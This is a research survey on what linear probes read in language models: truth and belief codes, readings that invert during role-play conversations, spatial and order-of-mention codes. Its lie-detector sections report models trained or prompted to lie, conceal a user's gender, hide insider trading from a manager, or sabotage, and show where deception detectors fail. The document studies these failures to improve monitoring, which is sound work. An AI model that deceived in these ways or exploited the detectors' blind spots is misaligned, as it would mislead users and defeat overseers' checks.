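Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand Moore's paradox. They asked the models whether Robin makes sense when she says things like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than coherent ones and more often than contradictions, as people do. In another version, Robin's teacher asks her to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment, so she no longer claims that the first half is true. This change raised acceptance of the paradoxical sentences by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not.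 Acceptance of ordinary coherent sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

The models seem to distinguish asserting from reading aloud, but perhaps without working out what Robin believes. Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked each model what Robin would say in each. In separate prompts, they gave the models a sentence and asked which situations she could be in if she said it. The answers often conflicted. Suppose Robin has seen proof that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it is not. Most of the models predicted that she would say it is unsafe and ruled out the Moorean sentence. Yet when given the Moorean sentence, many of the same models judged that she was likely to be in this situation. Some models also named Moore in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences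 rather than reason from the speaker's state of mind. They did not examine activations, so the models could still represent the speaker's belief without using it for this task.

Older models also had more trouble with first-person beliefs. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), they were right 80.7 per cent of the time on third-person beliefs but only 54.4 per cent of the time when asked to confirm a false belief that the user stated in the first person. They may have judged whether the belief was true instead of whether the user held it.

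### Looking for truth without labels

Researchers can label a statement by the facts, but they cannot directly label what a model knows. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, *contrast-consistent search*. It pairs each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of truth that the probe assigns to the two versions, training minimises

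(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

added up over all questions. The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when the probe is confident about one answer. The idea was that truth has this structure and few other features do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that any yes-or-no property of the questions fits equally well. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms would then be zero, although the probe's outputs don't depend on which answer is correct.

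Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews, each with an added line saying that a character called Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. Without labels, the method found a direction for Alice's opinion and failed to classify the reviews. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so the experiment cannot show whether the direction represented her belief or the expected answer. When a less obvious prompt explained Alice's general position without giving her verdict on each text, almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the texts that position concerned.

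Labels keep a probe from learning Alice's opinion instead of the truth when the two differ in the training data, but they do not determine how the probe will behave in new contexts. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that the outputs of truth probes depend on preceding sentences, often including ones that should make no difference.

### Readings that invert during a conversation

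Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth probe through whole conversations. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Their questions had yes-or-no answers, with "yes" correct for half. They inserted both answers to each question in turn as the model's reply, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and trained a linear probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then asked the same questions at different points in a conversation and computed

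margin = Σ (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

over all questions in a set. If the factual answer to a question scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores swap, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that the probe tends to rate the wrong answers as the factual ones.

In the first test, the user announces that it is "opposite day", asks for the opposite of every real answer, and gets two wrong replies, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probe separated factual from non-factual answers cleanly before the game, but by the end its margin on new science questions was negative. A probe for ethical answers also inverted. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model should give, which normally matches the facts. So they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the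 training data, still labelled according to the facts, and used the improved probe from then on.

They then replayed two longer conversations to Gemma as though it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general science questions held roughly steady, but for questions on the topic of each conversation it became negative. The model's accuracy changed in much the same way:

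| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After talk of consciousness | After talk of chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The readings changed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the effect did not depend on who had written the conversation. The inversion also appeared at every layer where the probe could reliably detect factuality, starting about a third of the way up the model.

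In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious. The readings swung back and forth as the model played one side and then the other. A lasting change of mind would not produce these swings, and Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn where the model criticises its earlier answers also moved the readings partly back.

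The probe's readings for general facts stayed steady, so the change of role did not simply reverse the code for truth. The readings fit better with a code for what the present speaker accepts, since a believer in chakras still agrees that sound cannot travel through a vacuum. The probe may instead read the expected answer, which is harder to rule out because a character who accepts a claim can also be expected to state it. Training on opposite day corrects for only one reason to expect a false answer.

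Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. Writing a story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly moved them, and writing one about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them somewhat more. This also fits a code tied to the present speaker, because the questions came after the story had ended, when the Assistant was speaking for itself again.

Probes found by contrast-consistent search were no more stable. Out of 100, Lampinen and colleagues kept the 70 that accurately classified general questions asked outside a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these fell below chance even on general questions. The effect of steering could also reverse. Steering along one direction made the model answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras before the chakras conversation and less often after it, while the effect on questions about consciousness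 stayed much the same.

The researchers tested few conversations and concepts. Smaller versions of Gemma changed less, and another model, Qwen3 14B, reproduced the opposite-day result but answered too few questions correctly for the other tests. The probe reads activations after the answer is in place, so the experiments cannot show that these activations cause the answer. Asking the question may itself change the role. The labels for consciousness are also open to dispute because they count a denial of conscious experience as the fact, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

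### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that role-play usually has much less effect on truth readings. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and probed false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that an aether transmits light. They scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

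After training on 300 answers in character, the model identified as the character 98 per cent of the time, but the readings on the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, to 0.43. When challenged, the model stood by those beliefs in 14 per cent of cases, often staying in character while it backed down. Still, for all 15 characters, the readings on false claims the character would have accepted rose relative to those on equally false claims the character would have rejected.

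More intensive training changed the truth readings more. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook raised the readings on the character's false beliefs by 0.12, and the model then defended those beliefs 62 per cent of the time. The largest change came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. It raised the readings by 0.28 on false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those responsible. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also reports that telling a model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the truth readings of false facts more when the facts came from a prompt than when they came from training.

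Role-play inverted Gemma's readings but barely moved Llama's. The frame may explain part of this difference, but it cannot be the main reason. Sturgeon and colleagues placed each claim in the user's message, so the present speaker was the user and not Darwin, yet their results did not change significantly when they moved the claims to the Assistant's turn. The role-play itself also differed. Lampinen and colleagues used conversations that ran for several turns and argued for the claims they tested, while Sturgeon and colleagues used a short description of Darwin, which does not argue for the claims.

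A model's truth readings can drift even when it isn't given a new character. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied the same probe after the user replied. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again, and the probe's estimate that they were correct rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate also rose when the model switched to the correct answer, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

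In this model, the probe therefore followed the answer that the model kept. That could reflect what the speaker accepts, or that an answer becomes more predictable once the model has given it. There is some evidence against the second explanation, since changes in the probe's reading were only weakly related to changes in the answer's likelihood. When probes were tested on new questions, however, the finding held only for Qwen2.5-7B and, with some corrections to the data, Llama-3-8B, and not for the four other models.

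### What a speaker says, believes and conveys

Deception involves at least three things: what a speaker says, what the speaker believes, and what the hearer is led to believe. Suppose someone is selling a car with faulty brakes.

| Case | The seller says | The seller believes | The buyer comes to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The brakes are fine" | they are faulty | they are fine |
| Mistake | "The brakes are fine" | they are fine | they are fine |
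| Misleading truth | "I had the brakes checked last week" | they failed the check | they are fine |
| Concealment | nothing about the brakes | they are faulty | they are fine |
| Line in a play | "The brakes are fine" | they are faulty | nothing about the brakes |

A perfect probe for false statements would flag lies, but also honest mistakes and false lines spoken in a play. It would miss deception that contains no false statement. *AgentDecept* (2026) therefore gives its probes separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

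Even a simple lie depends on the relation between two variables, whether the speaker asserts or denies a claim and whether the speaker believes it. As with the colour of an Othello disc, no weighted sum of the two is enough to identify a lie. A linear probe for lying can therefore work only if the model has already compared them, or if something else in the data correlates with lying.

Deception also depends on the hearer. In one experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model has made a trade using non-public information and reports to its manager, Amy. The researchers vary whether Amy has no record of the trade's source, a partial record, or one that names the source, and whether she will read the report. The trade stays the same, so the design can show whether a model's reporting depends on what the hearer knows. The same comparison would help test a deception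 probe, because a model cannot hide the source from somebody who already has it on file.

### Where lie detectors fail

Researchers disagree about whose belief makes a false statement a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, require the model to believe that the statement is false in the context where it makes it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the Assistant's usual belief as the standard, whatever character the model is playing. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm users whether or not the character accepts it. The two definitions can give opposite labels:

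| Who is speaking | What they say | A lie by the Assistant's usual belief? | A lie by the character's belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Assistant as itself | "The Earth is round" | no | no |
| the Assistant as itself | "The Earth is flat" | yes | yes |
| a flat-earther | "The Earth is round" | no | yes |
| a flat-earther | "The Earth is flat" | yes | no |

A probe trained on the Assistant's ordinary answers could learn to detect either what is true or what the character being played believes. If it learned the character's beliefs, its readings for claims about the Earth's shape would flip when the model played a flat-earther.

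To test this, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered either as the normal Assistant or as one of 15 characters with false beliefs. They first tested probes on each answer after the prompt that had produced it, which is easy because the prompt alone shows which answers are false. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also ran two tests of possible causes. In one, the character privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not told to express it. In the other, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follows it. The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for five earlier probes and a new one. Scores below 0.5 mean a probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

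| What the probe's training data contrast | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Character's private belief is false | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with reasons to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
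| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false facts, with some prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The character's belief explains only part of these results. A false private belief lowered some scores, but none of these probes fell below chance. All five earlier probes fell below chance when the correct answer broke an instruction, even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Those earlier probes seem to respond partly to whether an answer is the one the prompt calls for.

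The "Did you lie?" probe may be an exception. A flat-earther character who says the Earth is round has lied by its own standards, so a probe that reads the answer to this question could well give inverted results. In Gemma 4 31B, this probe was nearly perfect on all of von Klinski and colleagues' tests of possible causes, yet it scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt, which disobedience cannot easily explain. The researchers suspect an unidentified confounding factor, and the character's point of view is a plausible candidate.

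Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on data that include prompts demanding the wrong answer. The labels follow the facts, so the true answer is not always the one the prompt asks for. The probe scored at least 0.90 in all three models, with either arrangement of prompts. Llama therefore still carries a linear signal of what the Assistant would normally accept, even while playing somebody who disagrees. One of the other two models was Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues saw probe readings invert even after similar training. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so their results don't show whether the probe would still work in a long conversation, such as one about chakras.

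Detectors also have trouble with models trained to lie. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers both prompted lies and lies that come from training. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established kinds of detector performed near chance in many of its settings: a linear probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and a detector based on a model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions.

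Wrong labels could account for some of these failures, because a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Kretschmar and colleagues checked their models' beliefs, but Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that models trained to deceive, from seven families, held beliefs that contradicted what they said. They therefore trained 13 new models whose beliefs they could check. One believes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning mentions the belief, and it chooses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French.

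Detection remained poor. Median accuracy, averaged over lies and honest answers, was lower on trained lies than on prompted ones. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe from Liars' Bench, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the method based on unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a "Did you lie?" probe. A separate model that read the liar's reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

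A change of speaker cannot explain these results, because the Assistant gives both the honest and the dishonest answers in its own voice. Cooney and colleagues' comparisons suggest other causes. The two established detectors also did badly when the model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so the kind of lie seems to be the problem. They were trained on general facts, whereas "I don't have any information about your gender" is a lie about the speaker's own knowledge. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so the model's training is the more likely cause of that probe's poor results. The threshold also matters, because the Liars' Bench probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. It often ranked lies above honest answers, even though its threshold failed to separate them.

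More recent results are better. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports probes that detect sabotage and catch lies that a model's written output does not reveal. For one test, the researchers kept questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that made it switch. They label the new answer deceptive because it contradicts the original belief, but if the model has come to accept the hint, it is mistaken, not lying. The reading from Tran's probe rose when a model adopted the correct answer from a user, so the reading researchers would use to check what a model believes can also change when its answer does.

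## Places and facts in the world a text describes

Many facts that a model has to represent do not depend on who is speaking. Marseille is south of Paris for both the Assistant and the user, so the argument from shared rules, which favoured "mine" and "yours" in Othello, gives no reason to store its position relative to a speaker. We would therefore expect absolute coding, and the evidence supports it for places and dates that models learn about in training. For facts introduced in the current text, recent experiments suggest that models use a frame based on the order in which the text states them, rather than one tied to a speaker or to the scene.

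### Latitude, longitude and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places, from Los Angeles to the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of each name. The usual score for predicting a number is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe ÷ squared error of always guessing the average)

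so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. On places left out of the probe's training, the largest model scored 0.91. It scored 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.75 for the dates of news headlines, but only 0.36 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Non-linear probes did hardly any better.

A probe could score well even if the model contained no map and encoded only which country each place is in. The probe could learn to output about 46 degrees north for any French place and about 42 for any Italian one, so the coordinates would come from the probe's training rather than from the model. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the training data, so the probe could not learn coordinates for them. They then measured the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true position than it put the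 target itself. This share rose from 7 to 16 per cent when the target's country was left out, still below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The probe tended to place the missing countries correctly relative to the others, but not at their true coordinates.

Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into degrees. The probe's score doesn't reveal this conversion. If a model measured every place on a flat map from New York, along tilted axes, a linear probe could still recover latitude, because the conversion takes only a weighted sum and a constant. The probe would fail only if the origin changed from text to text, as the current speaker does. A high score shows that the frame is fixed, but not where its origin is. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that later work look for the model's own coordinates instead of reconstructing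 human ones.

The model also uses some of this information. In the smallest Llama 2 model, the activation of one neuron correlates with the release dates of songs, films and books (0.77). Fixing that neuron at different values changed the decade in which the model predicted a work was released.

However, none of these prompts contained an observer. They were bare names, sometimes preceded by a request such as "What is the latitude and longitude of". The results therefore show that an absolute code exists, but not how a model handles a relative phrase such as "three hours north of here". Testing that requires a text in which someone starts in one place and moves to another.

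### Exploring a grid or planning a route

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) on texts about a 4 × 4 grid. Each square has a random two-letter name that changes from text to text, and a walk is written as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", for example. One model learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. Another learned to write the shortest path between two squares, given a walk that visits all 16 squares exactly once.

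The explorer developed a map, and by layer 8 of 12 a linear probe could read a square's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The planner's activations had no such clear layout, and squares that mirror each other across the middle of the grid looked nearly identical in them.

Baumgartner and colleagues then tested whether the models rely on a map. Going north, east, south and west brings a walker back to the start. In coordinates, the walk runs

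(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 0)

and the model has to name the first square again. The researchers erased the activations of all the earlier direction words at the input to one layer and checked whether the explorer could still complete loops of four to twelve moves. When they did this in the early layers, it almost never could. From layer 8 onwards, it always could, so by then it had turned the moves into a position and no longer needed them. The planner's performance recovered only gradually, and it depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. In this respect it resembles Hauser's desert ant, which keeps a running record of its journey.

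The tasks help explain the difference. A random walk keeps returning to old squares by new routes, so to name a square the explorer must recognise it however it got there, and coordinates work well for this. The planner's walks never visit a square twice, so its training never required this. The explorer also generalised far better to a larger, 5 × 5 grid. It predicted 98.3 per cent of steps correctly, while the planner got only 3.6 per cent of the straight paths from one edge to the other right.

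The explorer and the planner differ in several ways, though. During training, the explorer was scored on every step of the walk, while the planner was scored only on the final path. Further training the planner on random walks of 10 to 50 steps improved its generalisation but left it just as dependent on the direction words. This suggests the kind of walk is not the whole explanation, although a model may also keep a method it has already learned. Training a planner on random walks from the start would help distinguish these possibilities.

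Even the explorer's map was gone by the last two layers, where squares were grouped by the moves they allow. The four corners formed four clusters, and the central squares, which allow every move, merged into one. As with Claude's "operative" emotions, the final layers represented what mattered for predicting the next token. A probe for coordinates therefore has to read the middle layers.

### Position and heading in general language models

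The evidence for maps is weaker in models that have not been trained on a spatial task. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on three kinds of puzzle, which the models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. The first kind gives the relative positions of pairs of objects ("A is left of B") and asks about two objects that the text never compares directly. The second describes a person turning several times and asks which way they end up facing. The third lists movements and other operations, such as reflections, and asks for the final coordinates.

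The best probes in English scored an R² of 0.38 for the position of one object relative to another and 0.40 for the final coordinates (0.46 in Chinese). Every probe scored about zero for heading. Position scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the last layers. Copying middle-layer activations from a puzzle with different movements shifted the answers towards that puzzle's outcome, so the models use the information the probes decode.

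Every list of movements began at the point (0, 0, 0), so the final coordinates were also the displacement from the start. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish an absolute code for position from one relative to the start. A probe trained only on the Assistant's turns similarly cannot distinguish the Assistant from the present speaker, because the two are always the same in its training data.

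The zero for heading is open to two readings. An and colleagues conclude that the models do not represent heading as a variable they can manipulate. But a model could instead store the starting direction and the total turn separately. The final heading is their sum, and An and colleagues' probes had to predict its cosine and sine:

cos(start + turn) = cos(start) × cos(turn) − sin(start) × sin(turn)

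The right-hand side consists of products, so a linear probe could score zero here for the same reason as with disc colour in Othello. But the models' answers fit An and colleagues' reading better. Qwen solved only 23 to 28 per cent of these puzzles, close to chance, so if it represented both parts, it rarely combined them.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* describes a related task, which is to track a series of turns and name the object in view after the last one. Suppose you face a lamp, turn left by 90 degrees and see a plant, turn right by 180 degrees and see a clock, then turn left by 90 degrees. You are facing the lamp again. If the last turn leads to a view the text has not described, the correct answer is "unknown". People got every puzzle right, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on images as well as text, got 49 per cent right from text alone.

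Probes could read the direction and size of each turn with over 99 per cent accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the text had just stated both. They were much worse at reading the resulting orientation. The study calls this orientation "absolute", but the text gives no compass directions, so it can only be measured relative to the first view. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the orientation became easier to read up to about layer 20 of 28, then harder. These later layers contained a few attention heads that affect the answer most. One head attended to all the objects mentioned, and others then attended to the object the model chose.

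The researchers conclude that the model encodes the viewpoint but fails to *bind* it to what is visible from there. In support of this, training only those attention heads raised accuracy from 49 to 79 per cent, so the earlier layers must have supplied enough information for many more correct answers. But training the whole model raised it to 96 per cent, and the orientation was already hard to read, so some of the errors probably arise before any binding. Current methods can handle the task, since Qwen3-VL-32B got 97 per cent right when it could reason in writing first, compared with 70 per cent when it had to answer at once.

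Binding also requires a change of frame, from a direction in the room to a position in the text, because the model can use "where I faced at the start" only if it links that direction to the first object mentioned.

### Alice, Bob and the second fact

Suppose a model reads "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and then the question "What does Bob eat?" It could search for the fact about Bob. Or it could work out that Bob's fact came second and search for the second fact. Both methods give the right answer, but they differ in what the model has to represent just before it replies. Swapping the two sentences separates them:

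| | Alice's fact comes first | Bob's fact comes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Question about Alice** | first fact | second fact |
| **Question about Bob** | second fact | first fact |

This has the same form as the Othello table. The name replaces colour, the order of mention replaces ownership, and the arrangement of the sentences is the role variable.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and subtracted the activation for the question about Alice from the one for the question about Bob. If the model codes the question by name, the difference should be the same in both columns of the table. If it codes the question by order, the difference should reverse. Zhou's hypothesis is that

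activation ≈ context + address of the fact asked about

where the address depends only on whether the fact comes first, second, third and so on. Within one text, the context cancels when we subtract. Going from Alice to Bob then leaves (second address − first address) in the left-hand column and (first address − second address) in the right-hand one.

The results fit this closely in Qwen2.5-7B, somewhat less so in Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B:

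| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the change with new names, same order | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Cosine of the change with the facts reversed | −0.93 | −0.82 | −0.85 |
| Variance explained by order of mention | 66% | 29% | 49% |
| Variance explained by person | none | none | none |
| Steering reaches the intended fact | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| The same, using the model's own activation for that question | 97% | 96% | 92% |

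The rows on variance come from lists of four facts and describe how activations differ between questions about the same list. The comparison with "person" is not entirely fair, because the names changed from list to list and there is no reason to expect the third name in one list to resemble the third in another. Zhou therefore also kept the same four names and foods and only rearranged them. Order still explained 64, 22 and 44 per cent of the variance, while the person explained between −4 and 2 per cent. (A negative figure means that the prediction is worse than none.) Adding the name to order explained another 2 to 10 percentage points, so there is still a faint trace of the name that a sensitive probe might find.

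To test steering, Zhou averaged the change from one position in the order of mention to another over many lists, then added the resulting vector once to a question about a new list. If the new list begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth.", adding the vector for first to second while asking about Petra should produce "amaranth". The vector contains nothing about amaranth, so the answer must come from the new list. Each list had four facts, and random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended one.

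In these lists, the second fact also contains the second name and is always the same distance from the question. To separate facts from names, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", where Carol is the third name but appears in the second fact. In every model, the activations for questions about such lists were closer to the typical activation for the fact's place than to that for the name's place in at least 96 per cent of cases. Steering by the order of facts worked in 65 per cent of cases in Qwen, and steering by the order of names never worked. When filler text changed the distances, steering with the vector still selected facts by their order much more often than by their distance from the question.

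The frame changes from layer to layer. In the first layer, the name in the question explains 93 to 99 per cent of the variance. Order explains the most in the middle layers, and the answer itself does after that. In one of Zhou's examples, Gemma reads a list in which the first food is apple crumble and the second is pear tart, then a question about the first. Its activation is then replaced with one from another list, where the question was about the second food, baked trout. When the replacement is made at layer 22, Gemma answers "pear tart", the second food in its own list. At layer 33, it answers "baked apple crumble", which adds the first word of the other list's answer to the answer from its own list.

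The code also changes during training. Zhou followed OLMo-2 7B from early in its training. After 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts left the change between questions almost the same (a cosine of 0.98), as expected of a code for names. By 42 billion tokens, reversing the facts reversed the change (a cosine of −0.61), although the model still answered only half the questions correctly. The model therefore learned to code these questions by order of mention after first coding them by name.

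### Ordering marks and lookbacks

Zhou's result builds on evidence that models mark people and objects by their order. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked the model what Carla believes her container holds. Their main experiments used Llama 3 70B.

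They describe a mechanism in two steps, both of which they call *lookbacks*:

1. The model gives each person, container and drink a mark for "first" or "second", and copies the marks of the person and container to the token for the drink. When the question mentions Carla and her container, their marks reach the last token. An attention head there finds the drink with matching marks and retrieves its mark, "second".
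2. A later attention head uses "second" to find the drink itself and retrieves "coffee".

To test this, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and has tea, and copied the activation at its last token into the original story. When they copied it at layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is Carla's drink in neither story. The activation at those layers must have encoded "the first drink", which was Bob's beer in the original story. The results were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

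The model uses the same mechanism to answer a question about Carla's belief. It looks up an entry in the story, so it doesn't need a separate record of her mind. When the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model appears to use another lookback to bring her information into the answer about him.

Prakash and colleagues found the marks within individual stories, while Zhou showed that one vector works across lists and that it counts facts. Order had already played this role in Bogdan and Lindsey's slots for the current and previous character, and in the brain signals Wittmann and colleagues studied for players in random order.

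### A frame fixed to the text

"The second fact" gives a position in a list, where the origin is the start of the list and the unit of distance is one fact. The position is not egocentric, because it stays the same whoever asks the question and whichever way anybody in the story is facing. It doesn't describe the surroundings either. If the woman in the car park retells her story and mentions the ball before the car, the ball's place in the order changes, but everything in the car park stays where it was.

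Order in the text could be called allocentric if the text counts as the surroundings, since the order is the same for every reader. But a text then has two sets of surroundings, the scene it describes and the page itself, and a researcher has to say which one the label refers to. Zhou's reversal test changes the page but not the scene, which separates the two frames, just as moving a monkey's eyes while keeping its head still separates an eye-centered frame from a head-centered one.

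A probe that reads the middle layers to detect "this question is about Bob" has labels in the wrong frame if Bob's place in the list varies. If Bob always comes second in the training data, the probe's readings will invert on lists where he comes first. A probe labelled by where things are in the scene has the same problem when the text describes them in varying order.

### Where order is not enough

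Order of mention becomes less reliable as texts get longer. In another set of Zhou's lists, steering Qwen reached the intended fact in 76 per cent of cases with four facts, 50 per cent with six and 34 per cent with eight. The first fact was the easiest to reach, and the addresses of later ones were closer together. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the rates were 45, 42 and 14 per cent in the three models. Zhou also cites Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, who found that position becomes a less reliable guide in the middle of long lists, and that models retrieve facts there by other means, including the words themselves.

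In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and replaced the activation at the first "Beth" with the activation for "Eve" from a similar text about another family. The models then answered as though Eve were both Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. A code for position in the text would explain the first answer but not the second, because the sentence about Carol still named Beth as her mother. Scrambling the models' position signals made little difference.

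Qin and colleagues conclude that the models give each person a mark for their role in the whole family and add it to a representation of the name. Both mentions of Beth share the same mark. This need not conflict with Zhou's findings, because Zhou examined the activation after a question that one fact can answer, whereas Qin and colleagues changed the activations of the statements themselves and asked questions that require connecting them. But it does mean that order of mention does not fully explain how models keep track of what they read.

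They also tested whether the models give each person a coordinate for their generation. If Alice has daughter Beth, who has daughter Carol, and each daughter is one step down, then Alice is at 0 and Carol is at −2. If the text instead begins "Alice has mother Beth", Beth is at +1 and Carol is at 0, which makes her Alice's sister. The researchers took the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second text and put them into the first. If the models had stored Carol's coordinate, they should then have treated her as Alice's sister. In most cases they still treated her as Alice's granddaughter, so they had stored only the link from Beth to Carol and followed the chain when asked. The exceptions were mainly in family trees, where some answers moved towards the stored coordinate. Some models may therefore also keep a rough position for each person. These families were new to the models,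 whereas the model in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment had learned the cities' positions from a vast amount of text.

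## How to test for a concept when its frame is unknown

A company that wants to detect deception in its chatbot's conversations needs to know who is misleading whom. The model might represent this by name, by who is speaking or by order of mention, or it might not represent it at all. One probe with one set of labels can't separate these possibilities. The experiments on monkeys' eye positions and on emotions in dialogue suggest a procedure that can:

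1. Write the concept out with a place for each person in it.
2. List the frames that could fill those places.
3. Build texts in which person, role and value vary independently.
4. Train a separate probe for each combination of person and role.
5. Test every probe on every other combination.
6. Add the resulting directions to the activations and watch the model's behaviour.
7. Repeat the tests with speakers who played no part in the training.

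### Two sellers and two inspection reports

Written out, the concept is that X is misleading Y about a claim if X tries to make Y believe it, X believes it is false, and Y does not know better. The model could fill the places of X and Y in at least four ways:

- by identity (the Assistant is misleading the user, or the reverse)
- by speaking role (the present speaker is misleading the other speaker, or the reverse)
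- by order (the first party in the text is misleading the second, or the reverse)
- not at all (somebody here is misleading somebody)

The test transcripts have to separate the possible frames for a concept such as lying. Suppose the Assistant is selling a car and the user is selling a bicycle. The transcript begins with the results of both inspections and a note that each party has read only the report on its own goods. Each party claims, "It passed its inspection last week." Whether that is a lie depends only on the inspection results. The two then arrange a meeting, using the same words in every transcript, and the researcher records the activations at the end of these later turns. Either party, both or neither can be lying. Combining these four cases with swaps of the goods, the first speaker and the order of the reports gives 32 transcripts per scenario.

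The wording stays the same because probes easily pick up style instead of deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) rebuilt a published deception direction for Llama 3.3 70B, the average activation of deceptive characters minus that of honest ones. On one dataset, the direction usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.148). When the lies were denials of knowledge, this kind of direction depended more on the wording of the reply than on whether the model knew the answer. The study found a better direction by writing the same denial into the reply after every question, so that only the model's knowledge varied. Directions found this way separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, and narrowly in a third.

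The sellers' transcripts still have a confound, because a liar always has faulty goods and a probe could detect the fault instead of the lie. The researcher needs control transcripts in which the other party has also read the report. The goods are still faulty, but nobody is misled, so a probe for misleading should give a low reading.

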